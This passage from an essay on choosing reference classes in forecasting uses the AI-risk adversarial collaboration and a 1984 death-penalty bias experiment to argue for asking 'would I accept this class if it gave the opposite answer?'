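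Neither class gives a clear base rate for AI. The sceptics' class includes centuries in which nobody had machines that could do most human work. Outcomes in the concerned group's class vary by place; Africa, for example, kept most of its large mammals. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute post noted that both groups saw the difficulty of using base rates for unprecedented events as an important part of the concerned side's case.

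Both groups gave about a 90% chance to AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive work by 2100, so a better reference class for when such AI will arrive would hardly reduce the gap between them. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how quickly. It is hard to say how much of that disagreement came from their default assumptions, because the groups also reasoned differently. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

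Another commenter suggested that the positions themselves might explain this difference. A sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who expects a break with the past has to explain what will cause it. The concerned group may therefore have used long arguments because its conclusion required them, not because it generally trusts such arguments.

The institute's researchers mention motivated cognition as one possible reason why the groups converged so little. A third commenter thought it more likely in the concerned group, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas superforecasters could accept a risk of 2% or 3% without losing much. But superforecasters also have a reputation for sober judgement to protect.

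Adversarial collaborations on other subjects seem to change more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists who disagree can often run an experiment and get the result within months, which people arguing about 2100 cannot do.

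### Considering the opposite

A forecaster without an opponent can try to argue the other side herself. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People tended to think the study supporting their own view was better done. Asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible didn't help. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

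This fits Chang and colleagues' reading of earlier research, which was that merely teaching people about biases was the least effective approach and that showing them a procedure for checking their judgement worked better.

To apply the procedure to reference classes, a forecaster would ask, "Which class would someone on the other side choose?" and "Would I still accept my own class if it gave the opposite answer?"

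The enthusiast forecasts a 58% chance of success because 7 of 12 factory-made technologies succeeded. To answer the second question, she imagines that only one of the twelve had succeeded. If she would then object that most were small gadgets, unlike the power plant she is forecasting, that objection applies equally to the real figures. If she would still accept the class because she has good reason to think that factory production matters most, she can keep it. The sceptic, who prefers the class of all 200 energy technologies, should imagine that 80% of them had succeeded and ask whether he would then complain that most are decades out of date.

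People on both sides of the AI dispute could do the same. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute post asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on most subjects or only on this one, where such arguments support its conclusion. The sceptics could ask themselves whether they would still assume slow change if that assumption led to a forecast they found alarming.

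Neither the death penalty experiment nor the Good Judgment Project's training tested these questions on people choosing reference classes, so it is a reasonable guess that the questions would help them. The evidence on related habits is mixed. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters who weighed conflicting perspectives in their explanations were more accurate, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 in the two sets of tournaments. But in the project's fourth year, forecasts were less accurate when people ticked the box for considering other perspectives. Both findings are correlations, and the box also covered surprises such as revolutions and new technologies.

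The experiment described earlier, in which researchers swap the base rates of two classes, could test the procedure directly. One group of participants would choose a class without further advice, a second would be told to be objective, and a third would answer the two questions first. If swapping the rates changed the choices of 30% of participants in each of the first two groups but only 10% in the third, the questions would have reduced motivated choice, while the request for objectivity would have had no effect.

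Even then, the method would depend on an honest answer that nobody else can check. A forecaster who badly wants her technology to succeed may sincerely believe that she would have accepted a base rate of 8%. She may also choose a reference class for the other side that is easy to dismiss. Asking a real opponent to name the class takes more effort, but an opponent has good reason to pick a strong one.
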